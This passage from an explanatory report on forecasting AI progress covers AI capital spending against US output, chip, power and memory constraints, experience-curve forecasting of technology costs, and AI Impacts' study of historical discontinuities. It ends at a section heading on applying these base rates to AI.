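According to 王, S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies (the five above and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If both trends continued, the gap in 2029 would be the largest yet. S&P's forecast therefore implies that capex growth will slow a great deal, or that AI will bring in cash much faster than the trend.

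Companies this profitable could probably borrow a few hundred billion dollars in 2027. But a $50 billion deal is weak evidence that they could raise the trillion dollars the trend requires in 2028.

### Spending as a share of the economy

Even with willing lenders, spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at $720 billion to $740 billion, equal about 2.3% of US output, assuming output of $32 trillion. If output grows 5% a year in current dollars, the time for capex to reach a share s of it is

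years = ln(s / 2.3%) / ln(1.70 / 1.05)

This gives 1.6 years for 5% of output and about three years for 10%.

| | Capex at 70% growth | Share of US output | Share if capex grows 35% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 15.7% | 6.2% |

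The 2027 figure is close to the $1.3 trillion the industry expects, according to 王. The 2030 figure is nearly as much as all private investment in the United States today, including housing. The trend could continue to 2030 only if AI greatly increased output or other investment collapsed. Halving the growth rate postpones the problem by several years.

Some of this spending happens abroad or has nothing to do with AI, so the total overstates AI's share of the US economy. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only investment within the US and puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. To separate AI from other computing, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributed purchases above that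 trend to AI. It then added data-centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment.

By this narrower measure, AI spending is already comparable to that on some famous projects. NASA's spending peaked at $5.9 billion in 1966, during the Apollo programme, or about 0.7% of US output. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, less than 1% of US output in 1945 alone. In the US national accounts, investment in communications equipment was a little over 1% of output in 2000, at the height of the telecoms boom. Railway investment in Britain was much larger, and economic historians put it at roughly 7% of national output in 1847. The four companies' capex would pass that share around the end of 2028 if it kept growing 70% a year.

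The railway figure shows that an economy can devote that much to one technology, at least briefly. But British investment fell sharply afterwards, and estimates of 1840s output are rough. Railway owners could also use their track for decades, while a company that replaces its chips every six years has to keep spending just to maintain its capacity. The comparison with Apollo and the Manhattan Project is weaker still, because governments paid for both and didn't need to earn the money back.

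### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

The leading laboratories have grown faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. With xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably less than half.

In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches 80% within five years. If the world's total instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, they reach 80% in three years. After that, their computing power can't grow much faster than the world's total.

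Continuing to quadruple would then require the whole industry to quadruple its supply every year. If speed per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Epoch AI puts spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so at that rate it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, almost a fifth of US output.

If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level and performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, the total computing power sold to date would still grow by about 80% in 2027 and 60% in 2028. On the earlier projection, chip makers will have sold about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 33 million of them that year. They would then sell 43 million more in 2027 and 56 million in 2028.

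### Power, factories and memory

Electricity is the constraint that developers can least easily overcome by spending more, because a large grid connection can take years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year) and its computing capacity every seven months (3.3-fold). Computing capacity per watt at the largest site has therefore risen by roughly 43% a year.

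Plans for the next two years fall somewhat short of that pace. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the largest site planned for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The seven-month trend would put the largest site at about 5 million. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they have little time left to build one by then.

If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt grows by the same 1.43-fold, power use grows about 1.75-fold a year. Epoch AI says only that AI draws tens of gigawatts. Assuming 30 gigawatts in 2026, demand would reach roughly 280 gigawatts in 2030, more than half the average output of all US power stations. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. With the same starting point and efficiency gains, computing capacity would then grow only about 2.2-fold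 a year.

A Stanford course page names energy as the binding constraint because its supply grows 15% a year while demand for AI computing grows 310%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AI can take a larger share of existing electricity and each new chip does more computing per unit of electricity. The page's figure for chip production, which grows 45% a year, is more useful. If the speed of each chip also grows 62% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, total speed grows about 2.3-fold a year. That is close to the observed 2.5-fold, so the total would grow more slowly if growth in either the number of chips or their speed dropped much below these rates.

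TSMC makes most of the leading chips and can't expand production quickly, as the 2026 shortage showed. Memory production is also concentrated. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as an emerging binding constraint and notes that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for about 70% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory. The rise in memory prices during 2026 fits that description. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, so this limit should loosen over a few years, unlike the limit that the size of atoms places on shrinking transistors.

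### How much further can chips improve?

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled that last limit in *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They assumed that designers gain speed by shrinking transistors and adding processor cores, and that shrinking must stop at roughly the size of a silicon atom. Using data on GPUs from 2006 to 2021, they predicted that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

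Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about 80 trillion 32-bit operations a second, just below that range, and the H100 does 67 trillion. These figures are poor evidence of a plateau, because Nvidia now gives much of each chip to matrix arithmetic on shorter numbers. At 4 bits, the B200 does 20,000 trillion operations a second. The model's physical reasoning about transistors may still be right, but its ceiling for 32-bit speed did not limit the arithmetic that AI developers use.

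Future growth is easier to judge if we separate gains that designers can repeat from those they can make only once. In Jensen Huang's comparison of the P100 with the B200, shorter numbers and sparsity account for a factor of eight in the 1,053-fold gain. The V100 of 2017 did about 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second on ordinary cores and 125 trillion on Tensor Cores.

| Source of the gain, 2016–2024 | Factor | Per year | Can it happen again? |
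| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | 4 | 19% | hardly |
| Sparsity | 2 | 9% | unlikely |
| Tensor Cores | 4 | 19% | not in the same form |
| Everything else | 33 | 55% | in part |

Two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit. "Everything else" is mostly more transistors and faster circuits, but some of it comes from building a bigger chip. The B200 has almost 14 times as many transistors as the P100, partly because it joins two large pieces of silicon, and it draws about 1,000 watts instead of 300. Dividing the 33-fold gain by the 6.5-fold rise in price leaves a fivefold gain per dollar in eight years, or about 22% a year before adjusting for inflation.

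This is less than half of the 49% in Epoch AI's recent series. It is a reasonable estimate if designers find no more one-off gains, but it may be too pessimistic, since they have found new ones before and a fall in Nvidia's profit margin would also give buyers more for their money. If companies also limited capex growth to 23%, the rate at which their cash flow has grown, the total computing power of new chips would increase about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, doubling every 20 months instead of every nine.

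## Do past technologies improve at steady, predictable rates?

Anyone who extends a trend in chip prices assumes that past improvement predicts future improvement. Researchers have tested that assumption on more than 50 technologies, including transistors and beer. Technologies that have been getting cheaper usually keep doing so at a similar rate, but forecast errors grow quickly. For a fast-improving technology, a ten-year forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

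### Does cost follow time or production?

Two simple rules describe how costs fall. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

y = B e^(−mt)

where y is the cost of one unit after inflation, t is the year, B sets the starting level and m is the rate. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

y = B x^(−w)

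where x is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. Each time x doubles, cost falls by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−w), which engineers call the learning rate.

Theodore Wright proposed the rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. He attributed the falling cost to workers' growing experience and better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only improvements in how a fixed design is manufactured. Chip makers change the design with every generation, so applying the rule to chips goes beyond his evidence.

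Early studies suggested that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, which corresponds to a w of 0.32. At that rate, a product that costs $100 after the first million units would cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million. After ten doublings, at about a billion units, it would cost $11.

If cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, or 10.6% a year. A researcher who ignored production and plotted cost against time would find a perfect Moore's law. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. If production grows exponentially, so that x = A e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A) / g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives

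y = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. In the example, m is 0.112 and g is 0.347, and their ratio is 0.32.

The two rules give different answers only when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production in the example started to double every four years instead of every two, the $100 product would cost $33 ten years later under Moore's law and $57 under Wright's.

Such changes are rare in the data, partly because cumulative production, the sum of all past output, smooths out yearly ups and downs. In figures from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the yearly growth of methanol production typically varied by about eight percentage points, while the growth of cumulative production varied by less than half a point.

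### Forecasting years that have already happened

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested the rules on 62 technologies. Their data came from the Performance Curve Database, which they built at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports and market studies. They included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken data on both production and cost (or price). Most of the technologies were in chemicals, computer hardware or energy, and the longest data series covered 39 years.

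Nagy and colleagues tested each rule by choosing a past year for each technology, fitting the rule to the data up to then, and forecasting the cost in every later year. They repeated this for every possible starting year and measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast cost.

They tried six rules:

| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
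| Wright with a one-year delay | Cumulative production up to the previous year | About the same |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but forecast badly, because a rule with more adjustable numbers can fit random variation in a short series. The other five rules performed similarly. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The choice of technology affected forecast error about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

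The narrow advantage of Wright's law is also of limited use in forecasting, because the test supplied the rule with actual production in later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict too. Lafond and colleagues did the same in their own test on 51 technologies, and Wright's law again did only slightly better. When one rule missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction. In both studies, the w measured for each technology was close to m divided by g, which confirmed Sahal's result.

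### How wide is a ten-year forecast?

A single predicted price is of little use without a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide that range should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then treated progress as a random walk with drift:

ln y(t) = ln y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

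Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. These shocks are permanent, unlike deviations from a fitted trend line. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is

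K² (τ + τ²/m)

(Here m is a number of years, not the rate in Moore's law.) The τ term comes from future shocks accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the average change from a limited record. An error in the estimated yearly rate repeats every year, so it matters more in longer forecasts, but a longer record makes it smaller.

For transistors, K was 0.24. The formula then gives these errors for a ten-year forecast:

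| Yearly changes on record | τ + τ²/m | 95% range, above or below the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 30 | 13-fold |
| 10 | 20 | 8-fold |
| 37 | 12.7 | 5-fold |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4-fold |

Even if we knew the past rate exactly, the forecast would still be uncertain by a factor of four in either direction. These ranges are also too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data, the squared errors were about twice what the formula gives. This seems to be because an unusually good or bad year often carries over into the next. Once they allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well, although beyond about eleven years progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

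This correction widens the range for transistors, which have 37 past changes, from 5-fold to between 9- and 10-fold in each direction. Transistor prices fell by an average of 39% a year, a trend that would make a transistor about 150 times cheaper after ten years, with a 95% range from 16 to 1,400 times. DRAM prices were more erratic, with a K of 0.38. The same calculation gives a central forecast of 90 times cheaper, with a range from 2.5 to about 3,200 times.

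AI chips have no yearly cost record as long or as clean as these, so any calculation for them is rough. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. Their fitted line gives a volatility, K, of about 0.28 for a technology that improves by 41% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. At that rate, computing speed per dollar would be 31 times as high after ten years. With 18 years of data, the 95% range for that forecast runs from less than 2 times to more than 500 times.

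That is far wider than the ranges forecasters usually quote. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% a year, which does not account for later shocks, would give a range of only 22-fold to 159-fold after ten years.

### Computing beside solar panels, genomes and milk

Nagy and colleagues argue that computing improves at an unusual rate, but that many other technologies also improve exponentially, only more slowly. They disagree with Bill Gates, whom they quote as saying that exponential improvement "is rare" and that information technology has spoiled people. The table gives Farmer and Lafond's rates, converted to ordinary percentages, and Epoch AI's recent figure for AI chips.

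| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time to become ten times cheaper | Years of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.7 years | 13 |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 4.0 years | 20 |
| Transistors | 39% | 4.6 years | 38 |
| DRAM | 36% | 5.1 years | 37 |
| AI chips, per unit of speed | 33% | 5.8 years | 3 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 23 years | 34 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | about 60 years | 20 |
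| Primary aluminium | 2% | about a century | 40 |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | over a century | 79 |

Batteries have improved at close to the solar rate. Even at solar's slower pace, the cost of a watt of capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, from about $1,910 in 2013 dollars ($256 at the time) to $0.82. The cost of coal has shown no trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become more expensive.

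DNA sequencing improved fastest, but its yearly cost changes varied by about as much as the average fall. According to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, this series measures the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, which is the same product every year. Few other series track a product that stays the same. Television sets, for example, got much better as well as cheaper, and the price per set doesn't reflect the improvement in quality.

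### Betting on solar and batteries

The best-known use of the method is in energy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). It combines Wright's law with random shocks of the kind Farmer and Lafond used.

They first tested the method on past data. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The method did worse for electrolysers, whose record is short and volatile, though its ranges were wide enough to show that the forecasts were uncertain.

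The models that inform climate policy had done much worse at predicting costs. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Part of the problem was that many models included a minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

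This comparison gives Wright's law some advantage, because the backtests used the solar capacity that companies actually installed, while the models had to project it. But Way and colleagues also cite a forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law and came much closer to the outcome than the models did.

Their own forecasts depend on how much of each technology the world builds. In a scenario that replaces fossil fuels by around 2050, solar electricity in that year would cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour (a 95% range). The whole energy system would have about an 80% chance of costing less than one that keeps using fossil fuels, with an expected saving of roughly $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year, or $5 trillion at 5%.

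A twentyfold range for solar can support a fairly confident conclusion because the question is only which of two systems costs less. Way and colleagues got similar results with Moore's law, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether production causes the savings. AI forecasters often need to estimate the amount of computation in a given year, and a twentyfold range is much less helpful for that.

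### Which technologies get into the data?

A technology that fails early rarely leaves a 20-year price series, and researchers who publish cost curves tend to choose products whose costs fell. The Performance Curve Database collects these published curves, and many of its chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased. They think the classic figure of a 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is "almost surely" a symptom of such bias.

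Farmer and Lafond's selection adds to the problem. They dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power, after looking at each one's whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would stop improving. Farmer and Lafond's results held up when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but this check could not reveal bias from the first selection, because the random half would share it.

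Way and colleagues accept that the rules apply to a minority of technologies. They say costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority", including carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. They claim that a technology with a long record of improvement tends to keep improving. Selection bias is therefore a smaller worry for computer chips, which have such a record, than for a new kind of hardware with only a few years of sales.

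In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate yearly improvement rates for nearly every technology they could define, whether or not anyone had recorded its price. This greatly reduces the selection problem caused by missing price data, but the rates are estimated rather than measured.

Even so, engineers now use learning rates for technologies with almost no track record. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's law in its cost estimates for fusion power, including magnets and lasers. It treats the learning rate as a source of uncertainty, which is sensible because there is no fleet of commercial fusion plants to measure it from.

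### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

Sahal's result means that a good fit to Wright's law is weak evidence that production lowers costs. Milk, for example, has one of the highest learning rates in Lafond and colleagues' data, at 83% per doubling of cumulative output, compared with 45% for transistors and 23% for solar panels. Milk's rate is high because its cumulative output grows by less than 1% a year, so each doubling takes decades and even slow improvement adds up to a large change.

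Lower prices can also cause higher production, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. And Lafond and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee that found some technologies improved greatly before much had been produced.

The Second World War offers a better test. The US government ordered weapons because it needed them, regardless of changes in their price, and output rose and then fell, so production and time did not move together. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses a very large collection of data on wartime military production and finds that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to lower costs. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* finds that larger government purchases raised productivity on US aircraft production lines, mostly in plants already close to full capacity.

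This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, but the effect is about half as large as a simple reading of Wright's law implies. Wartime factories were also very different from modern chip plants, and much of the improvement in AI chips comes from new designs.

The difference matters if AI spending slows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and speed per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Dividing one rate by the other gives a w of 0.33 and a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly the classic figure. If the growth of the stock slowed to 1.6-fold a year, speed per dollar would then improve as follows:

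| Assumption | Yearly improvement in speed per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Moore's law: only time matters | 32% |
| Half time and half production, as in the wartime data | 24% |
| Wright's law: only production matters | 17% |

The calculation measures production in computing speed, so a faster chip counts as more production even if factories make the same number of chips. That makes a causal reading of the 21% especially doubtful.

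*The structure of technological learning* (2026) criticises the standard use of Wright's law on similar grounds. It argues that total production stands in for several causes of falling costs, and that the parts of one machine can get cheaper for different reasons. Its example is electrolysers, the technology for which Way and colleagues' backtests were least accurate. The same objection applies to AI servers, whose processors, memory and network links improve at different rates.

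### When the rate changes

Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks in trend. They argue that such breaks are too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts, and that their measured forecast errors already include the effects of these breaks. Their best evidence is that forecasts based on longer records, up to 16 years, were more accurate. If rates of improvement changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

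Computing's own history is less reassuring. Nordhaus's figures for the cost of computing allow a simple test of how a forecaster would have done by extending the previous ten years' trend in 1955, 1965, 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. Coyle and Hampton's rate for processors serves as the outcome for the 2005 forecast. If the cost of computing was as volatile as transistor prices, the corrected formula allows an error of roughly 25-fold in either direction.

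Four of the six forecasts would have been well within that 95% range, but two would have missed it, when a 95% range should miss only about one time in twenty. In 1985, the forecaster would have predicted a ninefold improvement by 1995, and the actual improvement was about 1,700-fold. In 2005, the same method would have predicted about a 440-fold improvement over the next decade, but processors improved only about eightfold.

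Six forecasts are too few to be conclusive, and the last combines two different data series. If computing was as volatile as DRAM, only the 1985 forecast would have missed, and only narrowly. But both misses were enormous and in opposite directions, so a forecaster can't correct for them by assuming that progress always speeds up or always slows down. Even the very wide ranges from Farmer and Lafond's formula are probably too narrow for computing.

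## How often does technological progress jump?

Statistical forecasts of steady trends allow for good and bad years, but occasionally a single invention brings a century's worth of progress at once. AI Impacts has collected such cases to help judge whether AI might improve abruptly, which would leave less time to prepare and could give one company or country a large lead. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs.

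### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it arrives at least ten years earlier than the previous trend would have delivered it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how researchers calculate this. They pick a metric with historical data, such as the longest bridge span, and decide for each new record what the trend had looked like until then. They nearly always treat it as either a straight line or an exponential curve, and take the average rate over the years they consider relevant. The size of the jump is then

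jump in years = (new record − last record) / yearly progress on the old trend − years since the last record

For an exponential trend, the formula uses the logarithms of the records. Because it subtracts the waiting time, a record that only makes up for a long pause doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the new record is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

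Nuclear weapons are a good example of a jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of it. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best explosive of 1942 scored 1.85. On an exponential trend, progress over those 1,142 years was ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 = 0.001146, or about 0.11% a year. The atomic bomb "Fat Man" scored about 4,500 in 1945, an improvement of ln(4,500 / 1.85) = 7.797 on the same logarithmic scale. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken 7.797 / 0.001146, or about 6,800 years. On a linear trend, it would have taken 3.8 million years.

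The number of years is so large partly because explosives had improved so slowly. Fat Man was about 2,400 times as effective as the best earlier explosive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved by 41% a year. At that rate, a 2,400-fold jump would equal only 23 years of progress, and a jump equal to 100 years of progress would have to be several hundred trillion-fold. Measuring jumps in years therefore makes large ones much easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones like those in AI.

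### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead. Ten of them caused robust jumps of over a century, and the other 53 caused jumps that were smaller or less certain. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten. The third column of the table follows AI Impacts' choice of a linear or exponential trend for each event. The last column is recalculated from AI Impacts' data, treating every trend as exponential.

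| Event | Metric | Jump in years | Jump if the trend is exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,080 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,330 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 60 |
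| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Effectiveness by weight | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 520 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | 34 |

AI Impacts used linear trends for seven of the ten jumps. If it had used exponential trends for all ten, five of the jumps would fall below a century, though all would still exceed ten years. Bridge spans grew by about 3.8 metres a year between 1826 and 1929, and a straight line may well describe that growth better than an exponential. But most trends in AI are exponential, so the last column is more relevant to AI.

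Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, and 53% had a jump of some kind. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in a given year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends stretch back thousands of years with hardly any data. The large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had one.

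Many famous inventions caused no jump on the metrics that AI Impacts examined. US deaths from syphilis fell around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Particle accelerators and communication cables improved smoothly, as did computer chess between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable deviation in chess was a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend. The image-recognition network AlexNet was also only a few years ahead, although the earlier trend covered just two years of competition results.

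### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. The 16 metrics of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six metrics measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a jump of more than a century. Three measured overall value, including cost, and had no jumps. The price-performance of AI chips is closest to these three, but they are too few to be strong evidence. Grace adds that they were hard to measure, so AI Impacts could have missed some jumps.

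One explanation is that engineers have usually already made the easy improvements to the features buyers care about. Features that matter less can stay far below what is technically possible until someone decides to improve them. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 42 kilometres high, when the previous record was about 17, but the shells were small and inaccurate, and Germany built the gun mainly to frighten Parisians.

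Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a new technology does not enter the record until it has enough range to make the crossing. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time aeroplanes could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, in 1919, they were four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once.

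The same was true of missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start at about 7,000 knots to reach the other side of the Atlantic. Before the first such missile, the record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, set by an aircraft in 1945. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted this jump.

New physics was behind two of the ten events. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and AI Impacts thinks this difference explains the jump in explosives better than the chain reaction does. The United States also spent an enormous amount on the bomb within a few years. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the physics may also explain this spending, since there was little reason to spend small sums every year on something that would only work after a huge investment. Physicists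 had understood the leading theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

### Faster progress after a jump

A jump was often the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. If jumps and rate changes were unrelated, we would expect only about eight of the 15 to have had a jump at any time, because only 20 of the 38 trends had one.

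| Metric | Event | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superconductor temperature | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, 1943 | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |

A likely reason is that a new kind of technology has many improvements left to make, while the old kind was close to its limits. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it. The link also has clear exceptions. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for almost four thousand years.

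### The choice of metric and trend

Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress at once in explosive power per unit of weight, but possibly no improvement in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development costs. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, also in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

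Whether the telegraph counts as a jump also depends on the metric. AI Impacts used the time to send a 140-character message. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month.

Estimates of how far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of the trend in ship size range from about 11 years to about 400. The 400-year estimate comes from AI Impacts, which used an exponential trend in the size of British warships because it had no full record for all ships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and a hyperbola fits their past growth better. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and none of the eleven jumps in warship tonnage remains. The hyperbola would still have been a terrible forecast, because it implied infinitely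 large ships by the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern*.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere studied the same ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and put the jump at about 40 years. Sempere measured the jump by length instead of weight, and counted the years until a longer ship appeared, in 1899. Sempere also studied the time needed to travel around the world. The first aeroplane to set the record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend in days, but about 40 years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of days. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the first trend and 27.5 years ahead of the second. The logarithm is the better choice here because a straight line would soon predict negative travel times.

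Poor data add to the uncertainty. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years, but AI Impacts suspects it doesn't know about earlier gins. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten events. That confidence is reasonable for errors in the data, but it doesn't cover the choice between a linear and an exponential trend, which alone decides whether five of the ten count as large.

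### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped, so its investigation can't show how often technologies jump in general. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It therefore describes its rates as a loose upper bound.

To get a fairer sample, Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology for *A prior for technological discontinuities*. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19 were "big". If a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies have had a large, robust jump, which Sempere rounds to 10%.

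Big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it was older. From this, Sempere estimates a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that does jump, and so roughly 0.1% a year for any technology. This matches AI Impacts' average, but the agreement is weak evidence because Sempere's one-third is a guess based on AI Impacts' own 32%, and the rest depends on one person's quick judgements.

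In a reply to Sempere, AI Impacts said it had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, seven of which Sempere thought had plausibly had a big jump. It had confirmed jumps in three of the eight, all of them large and robust. That share is close to the assumed third, but eight cases are only a small check.

Another commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that almost any development looks continuous to someone who searches through enough old records, and that what matters is whether it surprised the people it affected. The commenter's example was European ships, whose growth may have been gradual in Europe but seemed sudden to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the 50 judgements had not involved that kind of searching, and that radar counted as a discontinuity even though engineers had improved it in steps.

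### From base rates to AI

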